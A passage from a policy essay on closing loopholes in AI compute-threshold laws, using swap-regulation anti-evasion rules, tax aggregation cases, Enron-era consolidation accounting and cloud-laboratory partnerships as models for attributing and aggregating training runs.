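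Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs AI chips, may test another limit. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and core engineers. The companies did not notify the agencies, because the FTC has long taken the position that neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring counts as an acquisition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that the avoidance rule shouldn't apply, because even taken together the steps wouldn't have required notification and Groq can still license its technology to others. Two senators had already argued, in a letter to Nvidia, that a licence is worth much less to others once the engineers have left.

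If HSF Kramer is right, an aggregation rule adds up only what the statute already counts. For example, if an AI statute doesn't count inference compute, the total for all the steps would still exclude it.

### Adding runs automatically or only when planned

An AI statute could add related training runs together automatically, whatever the developer intended, or only if the developer planned them together. Under an automatic rule, developers can work out in advance whether they are over the limit, and the regulator doesn't have to search emails for evidence of intent. But the rule can cover far too much. If a laboratory trains twelve unrelated models in a year with 10^25 operations each, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold even though each model used only a tenth of it.

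A rule based on planning would leave that laboratory alone, but it would be harder to enforce and would miss some powerful models. Managers would soon learn not to write down that they intended to merge two projects. And if two teams began separate projects in good faith and decided a year later to merge their models, a court that followed *Penrod* would not add their runs together. This is a serious weakness because the statute exists to control what models can do, and the merged model would be just as capable as one whose developer had planned the merger from the start.

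The best approach seems to be to combine an automatic rule with a common-plan test. The statute should automatically add up all compute used to produce the same model's weights. When runs are more loosely connected, it should count them together only if they were part of a common plan, but presume one if the runs happened close together and shared staff or funding. The developer could rebut the presumption with its planning documents.

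Advance filing would make those documents more reliable. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers obtain authorisation before any training run planned to exceed a compute threshold. A similar filing would give the regulator a dated plan to compare with what the developer later did. However, if the filing threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer planning two runs of 7 × 10^25 would not have to file, so the threshold would have to be lower, perhaps 5 × 10^25.

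### Deciding which runs are related

Developers often start several new models from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Each new model's total should include the compute used to train the checkpoint. Suppose five teams start from a checkpoint that took 6 × 10^25 operations and each add 10^25. Each model then has a total of 7 × 10^25, and none is covered. If the statute treated all runs from a shared checkpoint as one project, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover five separate research projects. The 1.1 × 10^26 total would be correct if the developer later merged the five models. The definition should say that shared training counts only once, because adding the five models' totals would give 3.5 × 10^26.

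A rule on merged weights needs to limit whose training counts. Otherwise, a student who downloaded two public models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and merged them on a rented computer could qualify as a frontier developer. The rule could count only training by the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who had an agreement or informal understanding with them. It would still miss a product that sends each question to one of two separate models, because the product never merges their weights.

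Shared data is a poor test of whether runs are related, since many unrelated models learn from the same public web pages. A narrower rule could count the compute used to generate artificial training data, but the statute would have to specify how to divide it among models. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 operations generating a data set and uses it to train five models, each with another 7 × 10^25. If all the data-generation compute counts toward each model, all five reach 1.1 × 10^26 and are covered. If it is split equally, each reaches 7.8 × 10^25 and none is covered. Counting the full amount covers more ordinary research, but splitting it equally would let a developer lower each model's total by training a few extra models on the same data.

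Data rules are also harder to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies can probably tell from their existing records whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it uses. The companies can't verify what data the customer is using without access to its code and data. A regulator could therefore use cloud records to check the size and timing of runs, but would need the developer's own files to show that the runs shared a data set.

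Compute that ends up in the same weights can be added up without a time limit, because the earlier training still contributes to the model. The presumption of a common plan needs a time limit, because otherwise a laboratory might have to explain connections between projects many years apart. The tax cases give little guidance on how long the limit should be. The Seventh Circuit joined the steps of restaurant owners who had waited six months to sell, while the Penrods, whose steps were not joined, had waited eight.

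For AI, a window of about a year would be a reasonable starting point. A developer could wait thirteen months between runs, but if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every nine months, the developer would no longer need to split the work by then. After twelve months, a model that would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations would need only about 5.6 × 10^25 in a single new run. A much longer window would therefore catch few additional attempts to avoid the threshold, while requiring developers to explain more unrelated research.

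## Forbidding evasion by name: the US rules for swaps

An aggregation rule works only if the drafter has foreseen how people will divide things up. A legislature can also forbid evasion of a specific statute in general terms and let a regulator decide what counts as evasion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, has had such rules since 2012. They are a useful model for AI law because they protect a definition and a numerical threshold, and companies soon found two large ways around both.

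A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on a price or rate. For example, an airline might agree to pay a bank $80 a barrel for a fixed quantity of oil and receive the market price in return, without either delivering any oil. If the market price rises to $100, the bank owes the airline $20 a barrel. Regulators largely left this market alone until the 2008 financial crisis, when many firms turned out not to have set aside enough collateral to cover what they might owe. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought swaps under regulation. The CFTC's *Clearing Requirement Determination Under Section 2(h) of the CEA* (2012) explains that Congress wanted standard swaps to go through a clearinghouse, which becomes the counterparty to both sides and collects collateral, called margin, from each. Dealers also had to register and report their trades. All these duties depended on whether a contract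 was a "swap", and a bank can often produce the same payments with a contract that has another name. Congress therefore told the CFTC to define the main terms to include transactions and companies "structured to evade" the new rules.

### What the three provisions forbid

The first provision is part of the definition of a swap. Under eCFR's *§ 1.3 Definitions*, any transaction "willfully structured to evade" the swap rules "shall be deemed a swap". This remedy is deemed coverage, which means the law treats an arrangement as the thing its designer was trying to avoid.

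A deemed swap also counts towards the threshold for registering as a dealer. A firm must register once it and its affiliates have dealt in more than $8 billion of swaps over twelve months, measured by notional amount, the sum on which the payments are calculated. If a firm deals in $7.5 billion of ordinary swaps and $1 billion of disguised ones, its total is $8.5 billion and it must register.

The second provision, section 1.6, makes it unlawful to wilfully evade the swap rules, or attempt to, through activities outside the United States, including setting up companies there, according to FindLaw's *Anti-evasion*. The swap rules then apply to those activities.

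Section 50.10 applies only to the duty to clear. According to FindLaw, it forbids anyone to "knowingly or recklessly" evade that duty, or to take part in or facilitate an evasion. This covers a broker or adviser who helps with a scheme without being a party to the swap. The section also forbids abuse of an exemption from clearing, but doesn't mention any state of mind for that abuse. Under a separate section of the statute, a dealer that knowingly or recklessly evades clearing faces double the usual civil penalty.

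"Willfully" differs less from "knowingly or recklessly" than it appears to, because the CFTC interprets "willful" to include reckless disregard. The agency stated this in the 2012 release that adopted the first two provisions, based on earlier civil cases. A court could read the word more strictly, as the Supreme Court did in *Ratzlaf*. An AI statute could prevent that dispute by defining the word.

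### Business purpose, regulatory cost and labels

The CFTC doesn't treat a transaction as wilful evasion if its structure has only legitimate business purposes, but the transaction may be evasive if one purpose is to evade the rules. Two industry groups asked the CFTC to confirm that considering the cost of regulation was a legitimate purpose. The CFTC answered that businesses naturally weigh regulatory costs, and that trying to avoid them doesn't prove that a legitimate purpose is lacking. It declined to say that avoiding these costs was always acceptable.

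A securities industry group objected that hardly any transaction has a single purpose, so a promise about transactions with "solely" legitimate purposes helps nobody. The CFTC replied that it would consider all the facts and circumstances. It took the idea of a business purpose from tax law but said it wouldn't necessarily apply the idea as the tax authorities do, so a company can't rely on tax cases to predict the outcome.

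Deceit counts against a company, but the CFTC doesn't need to prove it. The transaction also doesn't have to break another law. One group proposed that requirement, and the CFTC rejected it because the rules target arrangements that may be otherwise lawful.

The CFTC treats the form, label and written documents of a transaction as relevant but not decisive. CME, a large exchange operator, accepted this for labels but argued that the documents contain the substance of a contract and should be decisive. The CFTC disagreed because a skilled lawyer could then write an evasive contract that looked innocent.

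The release illustrates this with a currency contract that normally settles four days after the trade. Two parties agree to settle sooner so that they can pass it off as an immediate, or "spot", exchange and avoid reporting it. The CFTC would treat the contract as a swap and could penalise both parties. If one party had given a false reason for settling early and the other had believed it, only the first would face a penalty. The CFTC would still apply the swap rules to both parties in similar future transactions.

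Companies also wanted examples of lawful planning. The CFTC refused to provide a clear test of safe conduct, saying such a test could give wrongdoers "a roadmap". But it created two safe harbours. One covers contracts that qualify for the existing exclusion for forwards, which are agreements to deliver a commodity later. The other covers products that the CFTC has approved or that a regulated exchange has certified as complying with the law. An exchange that certifies a product falsely is liable, but traders who use the product don't count as evading the law.

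The CFTC's most important concession was to agree with a commenter that an evasive transaction is a swap only if it meets the ordinary definition of a swap. The statute excludes certain options on bank deposits, for example, so the anti-evasion clause doesn't cover one designed purely to escape the swap rules. This makes the clause much weaker, because a contract that meets the definition is a swap whatever anyone intended. The clause therefore helps mainly against false labels and misleading paperwork.

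The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates swaps based on individual securities, decided not to adopt any anti-evasion rules. Those swaps already count as securities, so the SEC's existing rules apply to them. The broad definition of a security already covered much of what an anti-evasion clause would otherwise have to cover.

### Energy swaps become futures

A future is a standardised, cleared contract that is traded on an exchange, and its value can follow the same price as a swap. The statute excludes futures from the definition of a swap. In July 2012 the exchange operator ICE announced in *IntercontinentalExchange to Transition Cleared Energy Swaps to Futures in January 2013* (2012) that it would turn all its cleared energy swaps into futures the following January.

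ICE then brought the date forward. Swaps began to count towards the $8 billion dealer threshold after Friday, 12 October, and ICE made the change that weekend. By Monday about 800 energy swap contracts had become futures, according to Osipovich's *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives*. That day CME also began letting customers trade about 500 of its cleared energy products as futures. By January 2013, futures made up about 90% of energy trades on CME's clearing platform, up from 10% before the switch.

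A later CFTC text attributes the change to customers who demanded futures in order to avoid "burdensome and costly swaps regulations". A company with $12 billion of energy swaps a year could move $5 billion of them into futures, which would reduce its total to $7 billion and remove the need to register.

Rhode (2013), in *Written Testimony to the Commodities Futures Trading Commission*, said that futures based on swaps avoided six parts of the reform, including dealer registration, stricter margin requirements and faster public reporting. But he found that ICE's conversion of swaps into futures had little material effect. Trading volumes continued on their earlier trend, and traders had already been clearing these contracts as swaps.

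He was more worried about the interest-rate futures that followed. Clearinghouses set margin to cover five days of possible losses on swaps but only one day on futures. In one example, moving from swaps to futures cut the margin by 73%, which would leave a clearinghouse with much less collateral in a market shock.

The CFTC didn't treat the conversion as evasion. At a public discussion on 31 January 2013, its chairman said it was natural for "some realignment to take place" now that both markets were regulated (Gensler, 2013, *Chairman Gary Gensler's Opening Remarks at CFTC Roundtable*). He added that futures also had clearing, public prices and supervised intermediaries, and that Congress had modelled the swap rules on them. He put the US swaps market at around $250 trillion in notional amount and the futures market at around $30 trillion, so a great deal of swaps trading could still move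 to futures.

This response was reasonable for energy contracts, because Congress wanted clearing and transparency, and traders who switched to futures still had both. A case would have been hard to bring anyway, since futures were outside the definition and traders could rely on the safe harbour for certified products.

A developer that avoids an AI threshold usually moves to a category with few duties or none, so Gensler's reason for tolerance wouldn't apply. It might apply if the developer moved to a different set of safety duties. An AI regulator should therefore ask which protections still apply after the change, as well as why the developer made it.

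### Removing the parent's guarantee

Banks found another way around the US rules through their foreign affiliates. In guidance issued in July 2013, the CFTC made the treatment of a foreign affiliate's swaps depend partly on whether its US parent guaranteed them. This was sound, because a guarantee can leave the US parent liable for the affiliate's losses abroad. Over the following year, large US banks began to remove guarantees from swaps that their foreign affiliates made with non-US customers. The affiliates could keep trading much as before, but many of those swaps were now outside the US trading rules.

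Suppose a US bank's London affiliate deals in $20 billion of swaps a year, all with European customers that have no US guarantee. The whole $20 billion counted towards the $8 billion threshold if the affiliate's parent guaranteed the swaps, but usually none of it counted otherwise.

The anti-evasion rules were a poor fit for the removal of guarantees, even though the banks' motive was fairly clear. Removing a guarantee is a real change, because customers lose their legal right to collect from the parent. But a parent may rescue an affiliate to protect its own reputation even without a guarantee. In 2007 Citigroup took over the assets of investment funds that it had no legal duty to support. So the parent's risk may fall by much less than its legal liability does.

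The CFTC responded with a new test in its cross-border margin rule, published in May 2016 and listed in its *Final Rules, Guidance, Exemptive Orders & Other Actions*. The rule covers a foreign dealer if its US parent includes it in the group's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. A bank can delete a guarantee from a contract much more easily than it can remove a subsidiary from its accounts.

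However, the CFTC later took a narrower approach to the dealer threshold. Under a 2020 rule, an unguaranteed foreign subsidiary must count all its dealing toward the threshold only if it poses a significant risk to its US parent. The rule exempts subsidiaries whose parents have less than $50 billion in consolidated assets, and most of those that banking regulators or comparable foreign regulators already supervise. The majority of commissioners argued that this supervision was enough and that the CFTC should focus on significant risks to the US financial system.

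In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding the Cross-Border Application*, Behnam (2020) called the result "a gaping hole" in regulation. He argued that Congress had told the CFTC to regulate dealing as an activity, and that many subsidiaries too small to threaten the system individually could threaten it together. An evasion clause was little help here because the CFTC had written the exemptions into its own rule, so a bank that used them was doing what the rule allowed.

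### One case in ten years

The CFTC first charged anyone under section 1.6 in March 2023, more than ten years after the rule took effect. The defendants were the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, its founder Changpeng Zhao and its former compliance chief Samuel Lim. *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC’s Landmark Resolution of Charges* (Johnson, 2023) reports that they agreed to findings of liability in November 2023. Binance agreed to give up $1.35 billion of gains and pay a penalty of the same size. Zhao's penalty was $150 million and Lim's was $1.5 million.

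The evidence of intent was unusually good. Binance said publicly that it couldn't serve Americans, yet nearly 20% of its customers were in the United States. If a customer's internet address was American, Binance merely showed a pop-up window asking them to confirm that they were somewhere else. It also advised customers on hiding their location. The CFTC's complaint (2023) alleged that Binance told staff to discuss such methods with American customers on a messaging service that automatically deleted messages.

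Even so, the case doesn't show how much the evasion rule can achieve, because Binance would have been in serious trouble without section 1.6. The CFTC also charged it with offering illegal derivatives and failing to register, and the penalties covered all the charges together.

The CFTC doesn't appear to have brought a case under the deemed-swap clause or section 50.10. One explanation is that the rules deter evasion. The penalties are large, the wording is vague and banks have cautious lawyers, so banks may have dropped many schemes without outsiders hearing of them. When the CFTC proposed the rules, industry groups complained about the penalties and asked for clearer limits, which suggests that they took the rules seriously.

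The other explanation is that the clauses have almost no effect in practice. Exchanges and banks carried out the two best-known manoeuvres, the futures conversion and the guarantee removals, in the open. The CFTC responded to one with a public discussion and to the other with a new rule. But under the CFTC's own reading of the law, the clause did not cover the futures conversion, and probably did not cover the guarantee removals. These episodes therefore show that the clause is narrow, but they are weaker evidence about whether it deters the false labels it does cover.

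The lack of evasion cases probably has a lot to do with the CFTC having an easier charge to bring. If an evasive contract has to meet the definition of a swap anyway, the CFTC can charge the company with failing to clear or report that swap, and get the same result without proving that anybody meant to evade. The lack of cases in the last two years means even less, because the CFTC has cut back enforcement generally. *How CFTC Enforcement Shifted In 2025 And What's Next* (Payne and Newman, 2025) describes a much smaller docket after years with more than fifty new actions.

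Because nobody can measure how much an AI evasion clause deters, a legislature should assume that it will deter mainly crude schemes and that the regulator will have to amend its definitions to deal with clever ones.

### Ordering a bank to stop

The Volcker Rule, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, lets regulators act against evasion regardless of intent. The rule forbids banks to trade for their own short-term profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. If a regulator has reasonable cause to believe that a bank's activity "functions as an evasion" of these limits, it must order the bank to end the activity and, where relevant, sell the investment. The bank first gets notice and a hearing.

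The words "functions as" let the regulator judge an activity by what it does. Suppose a trading desk says it is buying bonds to meet customer demand, which the rule permits, but holds ten times what its customers ever buy and profits mainly from price changes. The regulator could order it to stop without finding an email in which a trader admits the real aim. The statute also expressly covers abuse of a permitted activity. This wording is an advantage, but it isn't clear that any regulator has ever used the power.

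| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-swap clause (1.3) | Transactions structured to evade the swap rules | Wilful, which the CFTC reads to include reckless | The transaction becomes a swap and counts towards the dealer threshold |
| Conduct abroad (1.6) | Foreign activities that evade the rules or attempt to | Wilful, on the same reading | The conduct is unlawful and the swap rules apply to it |
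| Clearing (50.10) | Evading clearing, helping others to do so, or abusing an exemption | Knowing or reckless for evasion, unstated for abuse | The conduct is unlawful, with double civil penalties for dealers that evade |
| Volcker Rule | Activities that function as an evasion | None | An order to end the activity and sell any investment |

An order to stop is most useful while the conduct is still going on. An AI regulator could use one to prevent two sister companies from merging their separately trained models, or to end a sham research contract. It is less useful once a model exists, because the developer can't undo the training and customers may already depend on the product. Deemed coverage then works better, because the model can stay in use while the developer takes on the duties it had avoided.

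### Writing the model into an AI statute

An AI version of deemed coverage would treat a model as covered if the developer had structured its training to evade the statute. The clause must say that it applies even if the model doesn't meet the ordinary definition. Otherwise the CFTC's concession would do far more damage here than it did for swaps, because a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would fall outside a definition that starts at 10^26, however strong the evidence that the developer meant to evade the statute.

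A deemed model should also count when the regulator decides which duties the developer has, just as a deemed swap counts towards the dealer threshold. The same approach works for revenue. The laboratory that books $400 million in licence fees also receives $1 billion of sales income disguised as computing for joint research. If the regulator counts both, the laboratory's revenue is $1.4 billion and it becomes a large developer under the $500 million test.

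The CFTC's treatment of innocent parties would also work well in AI law. A cloud company that rented chips to both sister companies, without knowing that they planned to merge their models, shouldn't face a penalty for the first merger. If it helps the same customers do it again, the regulator can reasonably expect it to ask questions. The law would need separate wording, like that of section 50.10, to cover companies that knowingly help.

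The foreign-conduct clause would cover a laboratory whose subsidiary trains a model in a country without an AI law. Under the California definition, the developer is whoever trains the model, so the parent could claim it had trained nothing. A clause like section 1.6 could apply the statute to the subsidiary if the group had moved the training there to escape it. The clause should also require a real connection to the legislating country, such as customers there or a parent that directs the training from there, because a foreign company with neither has nothing to evade. Congress is better placed than a state legislature to write such a clause because it has wider power over conduct abroad.

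The sentence about form is the easiest part to copy. It would stop a developer from relying on labels, such as calling a stage of further training "evaluation" or calling the same weights a new model. It would not apply to an accurate number, such as 9.8 × 10^25 operations recorded in a log.

Wilfulness is the weakest part of the model, because developers usually have mixed reasons. The divided training run that saves $7 million on electricity and $6 million on compliance isn't "solely" for a legitimate purpose, so it falls outside the CFTC's promise. But wanting to avoid regulatory costs doesn't prove evasion either, and the release provides no way to weigh one saving against the other. Including recklessness hardly helps, because the parent knew what it was doing and the dispute is about why it did it.

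The need to prove wilfulness does limited harm to the swap rules, because a contract that meets the definition of a swap carries the ordinary duties regardless of intent. But if a clause extending an AI statute to models below its threshold required wilfulness, a regulator that couldn't prove it couldn't apply even the ordinary duties. The statute could instead follow the Volcker Rule by covering whatever "functions as an evasion", and require wilfulness only for fines. That phrase alone is too broad, because it could describe any efficient model that performs like a covered one. The statute would have to protect ordinary distillation and early stopping by name, and treat a model below the threshold as covered only if the arrangement includes a contrived step, such as a division between companies that has no substantial technical reason.

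## Attributing one company's models to another: consolidation after Enron

A clause against contrived divisions between companies needs a test for which companies to treat as one. AI statutes use affiliation, but a company can pay for another's work, direct it and take the profits without owning it. Accountants face the same problem in consolidation, which means treating several legal entities as one. A parent company must include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts, so it can look less indebted by borrowing through an entity that doesn't count as a subsidiary. Enron, an American energy company, did this on a huge scale before it collapsed in 2001. American standard-setters rewrote the consolidation test in 2003, and again in 2009 after banks had found a way around the 2003 version.

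### Chewco and the 3% rule

In the late 1990s Enron was buying and building pipelines, power plants and other assets that would take years to earn much money. More borrowing would have threatened the credit rating its trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes how Enron's managers preferred to use special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for one narrow task, to borrow in the entities' own names.

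Enron could leave such an entity's debt out of its accounts only if an independent owner controlled the entity and that owner's own investment equaled at least 3% of the entity's assets and stayed at risk throughout. The 3% figure came from staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who regarded it as a minimum and said the right amount depended on the facts.

Since 1993 Enron had shared control of an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because neither partner controlled JEDI alone, Enron left JEDI's debt out of its accounts. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership, so it needed somebody else to buy CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, formed a partnership called Chewco to buy it.

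Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, and nobody wanted to invest. Kopper and a friend put in $125,000. Barclays Bank provided the other $11.4 million as "equity loans", under documents that used the word "yield" for interest. This let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied, so at most $4.9 million was at risk, about 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

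It was harder to say whether Enron controlled Chewco. Kopper ran it, but he wasn't a senior officer of Enron, and he had transferred his stake in Chewco's limited partner to the same friend. Powers and colleagues thought the control question could have been answered either way, so whether Enron had to consolidate Chewco depended on the missing equity.

In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997. Including Chewco and JEDI added between $561 million and $711 million to its year-end debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. This change and the correction for another entity linked to Fastow cut reported profits for those four years by $508 million, about 19%. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. Kopper, Fastow and others refused to explain Chewco's financing to the investigators, who never established whether the shortfall was due to carelessness or something worse.

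Enron could have complied by doing very little, which is more troubling for a drafter. If a genuine investor had put $11.5 million into Chewco and controlled it, Enron could lawfully have kept more than half a billion dollars of debt out of its accounts.

Enron also used special-purpose entities to "insure" itself against falls in the value of its investments. It funded these entities mainly with its own shares, so if the shares and the investments fell together, Enron would still bear the losses. Anyone who had asked who would bear them would have seen this. The deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

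### Counting expected losses

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, based its new rule, Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), on that question. It issued the rule in January 2003 and a revised version, FIN 46(R), that December. The rule covered "variable interest entities", broadly those whose owners have invested too little to finance them or lack an owner's usual powers and risks.

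The company that would absorb most of such an entity's expected losses had to consolidate it, regardless of who held the votes. If no company would absorb most of the losses, the company that would receive most of the expected gains had to consolidate it. If one company had most of the losses and another had most of the gains, the one with the losses consolidated, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. If no company had a majority of either, none consolidated, according to projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*.

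"Expected losses" has an unusual meaning here. It measures how far results could fall below their average, with each shortfall weighted by its probability. Suppose a bank sets up an entity that holds $1 billion of customers' debts, with three possible outcomes in today's money:

| Outcome | Chance | Value of the debts | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone repays | 89% | $1,000 million | $2 million above |
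| Some customers default | 10% | $990 million | $8 million below |
| Severe downturn | 1% | $900 million | $98 million below |

The average is $998 million. The expected losses are 10% of $8 million plus 1% of $98 million, or $1.78 million. If the bank has promised to cover every loss, it absorbs all of these expected losses and must consolidate the entity.

Now suppose the bank sells an investor a $10 million note that takes the first $10 million of losses. On average the investor gets back $8.9 million, but in either bad outcome it gets nothing. Its share of the expected losses is 11% of $8.9 million, or $0.98 million, which is 55% of the total. The investor must now consolidate the entity instead of the bank, even though the bank would still pay $90 million of the $100 million lost in a severe downturn.

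### Expected loss notes

Banks used this method for their commercial-paper conduits. A conduit buys debts such as unpaid invoices from a bank's customers and pays for them by selling short-term notes, called commercial paper, to investors. The bank earns fees and avoids the higher capital charges it would face if it lent the money itself. But the accounting paper *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007) explains that the bank typically also covers some of the conduit's losses and often lends to it when new notes won't sell. Because of this support, banks risked having to include conduits in their own accounts under FIN 46.

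GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reported that accountants and bankers planned to pass most of the downside to hedge funds, which would then have to consolidate instead. American Banker's *Market Leader Citigroup to Set Expected Loss Precedent* reported that FASB officials, including one who helped write FIN 46, were watching Citigroup's deal. It added that most of the industry and the federal bank regulators thought consolidation misstated a bank's risk.

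The size of the note depended on the bank's own estimate of expected losses. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quoted a manager at Mellon, whose conduit held $1.2 billion of assets and had not come close to a loss in twelve years. He knew that the accountants wouldn't accept an estimate of zero, so his team used rating-agency data on defaults. Mellon said its assumptions were conservative, but the rule gave banks an incentive to estimate low losses, since lower expected losses allowed a smaller note.

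FIN 46 changed behaviour. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that the volume of conduit paper began to decline when the rule arrived. In a Standard & Poor's survey reported in International Tax Review's *FASB rules will hobble structured finance, says market survey*, two-thirds of respondents thought FIN 46 failed in its aims of better disclosure and less corporate wrongdoing. Many of them were not neutral, because they sold the products the rule made more expensive.

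In August 2007 investors began to worry about the quality of conduits' assets and stopped buying their commercial paper. Gallo et al. (2024) describe how conduits then drew on their sponsoring banks to repay investors, and the Federal Reserve had to step in to limit the damage. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez treat conduits as an example of banks taking on risks without holding enough capital against them. Consolidated accounts wouldn't necessarily have prevented the run, because regulators had separately exempted the banks from the extra capital that consolidation would have required. But the run exposed the flaw in measuring responsibility by a majority of expected losses, since the banks' remaining share was the part that mattered in a crisis.

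### Adding power to the test

FASB replaced the majority calculation in June 2009 with Statement No. 167 (FAS 167). FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) put the statement into the accounting code. Under the update, a company consolidates an entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and a right to benefits or an obligation to absorb losses that "could potentially be significant" to the entity.

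In the worked example, the bank chooses the conduit's assets and could lose $90 million, so it consolidates the conduit whether or not it sells the note. The investor doesn't consolidate the conduit, even though it bears 55% of the expected losses, because it makes none of the decisions.

The code also has rules against particular tricks:

- Companies must disregard any term or transaction that has no substantive effect on who holds the power or bears the losses.
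- Money doesn't count as an investor's equity if another participant in the deal lent it. This rule, already in FIN 46(R), would have disqualified the Barclays loans without anyone having to find the cash security.
- Shareholders' right to dismiss whoever runs the entity generally doesn't count unless one of them can use it alone.
- A non-profit organisation is normally exempt, but not if businesses use it to get around the rules.

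FIN 46(R) had required companies to reassess who should consolidate, but only after certain events. *Back on-balance sheet* (2010) notes that they now had to do so continually.

Most countries outside the United States use IFRS 10, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in 2011. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity's main activities, its returns vary with the entity's results, and it can use that power to affect those returns. The last condition excludes an agent, such as a hired manager who runs the entity mainly for other people's benefit. The same test applies to every kind of entity. An investor with less than half the votes can still have power, for example if thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and never act together.

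### What "affiliate" leaves out in California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, defines an affiliate by control, whether held "directly or indirectly". This is wider than the federal bill's wording, but the act doesn't define control, so a court could include control by contract or consider only voting control.

The act also uses affiliates only to add up revenue for the $500 million threshold. If one affiliate trains a model, the act doesn't attribute that model to another affiliate.

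Suppose a cloud company gives a new laboratory $3 billion of computing, approves each training run and takes the exclusive right to sell the resulting models, but owns no shares in the laboratory. If the law defines control by voting power, the laboratory has no affiliates and almost no revenue, so it avoids the heavier duties of a large developer. The cloud company could also make the same deal with two laboratories, have each train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and then merge the models. A rule that adds together only the training of affiliates would count the two training runs separately.

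### A power-and-economics test for AI models

The accounting test needs one large change before it can go into an AI statute. It should be based on the decisions that most affect a model's risks instead of the activities that most affect an entity's profits. These decisions include how large a training run to attempt, which abilities to train for, what tests to run before release, and whether to release or withdraw the model. A company has power if it can make these decisions or stop the laboratory from making them differently.

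It should also need a significant economic stake, though not necessarily shares. FASB (2015) says that a lender or guarantor can be the party that consolidates. Most of the facts a regulator would look at can be evidence of power, of a stake or of both, depending on the contract:

| Fact | Evidence of power | Evidence of a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying compute | The supplier can withhold chips from runs it hasn't approved | It supplies them below the market price or in return for a share of profits |
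| Funding training | The funder approves the budget run by run | It gets its money back only if the model sells |
| Exclusive rights | The holder can block a release to anyone else | It keeps most of the income from sales |
| Directing development | The company picks the research leaders or the release date | None without a financial interest |
| Bearing losses | None without a say in decisions | The company guarantees the laboratory's debts |

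The cloud company with the $3 billion deal has both power and a stake, unlike a provider that rents out chips at the market price on standard terms. The statute would therefore treat the laboratory's models as the cloud company's too, count the cloud company's revenue, and add up the training at both laboratories if the cloud company merged their models. Each laboratory should still perform the ordinary duties, because it has the staff and the records, but the cloud company should answer for any failure.

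The test wouldn't cover every close partnership. It wouldn't apply to a laboratory that licensed its model to an independent cloud company but made its own decisions. To include the cloud company's sales, a legislature would have to count licensees' revenue directly.

JEDI's two partners shared control of it, so neither reported JEDI's debt in its accounts as it would a subsidiary's. Accountants have a reason to avoid counting one debt twice, but a safety law can hold two companies responsible for the same duty. If two investors must both agree before a laboratory releases a model, the statute should attribute the model to both.

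If the law defined a significant stake as, say, half the cost of training, the cloud company would get a hedge fund to bear 51% of the losses, much as the banks did. The law could safely presume that a stake above a certain percentage is significant, provided that a smaller stake could still qualify. Companies would have less certainty, but only those with power over a model's development would need to worry about it. They could repeat the assessment when a large training run begins, before a release and whenever the contract changes, which would be easier than doing it continually.

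### Cloud investors and their laboratories

Several real partnerships have some of these features. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three of them, using documents the companies had to hand over. Its evidence mostly runs up to September 2024. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

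The cloud companies' economic stake is easy to find, since they held equity or rights to profits and shared revenue from the models. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, so the investors largely supplied computing rather than cash. Some discounts on those services were much larger than certain advertised ones, though FTC staff couldn't compare them with other private deals. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. A test based only on losses would therefore have understated that company's involvement.

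Evidence of power is weaker and varies between the deals. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares. At least one partnership gave the cloud company consultation rights and advance notice of important decisions. Another effectively stopped the laboratory from releasing a model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Such access to technology is valuable, but it isn't the power to decide what OpenAI trains or releases.

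The FTC staff drew no legal conclusions, and the agency was concerned with competition. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported publication and warned against letting large technology companies control AI innovators to weaken competitive threats.

In November 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google's partnership with Anthropic hadn't given it material influence over the company. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but hadn't gained actual control. Merger law concerns influence over commercial policy, so these findings don't establish who decides on safety tests. Still, they suggest that a power-and-economics test would attribute each laboratory's models to the laboratory itself. Attributing them to the partner would have made little difference to either laboratory anyway, since each sells far more than $500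 million a year on its own.

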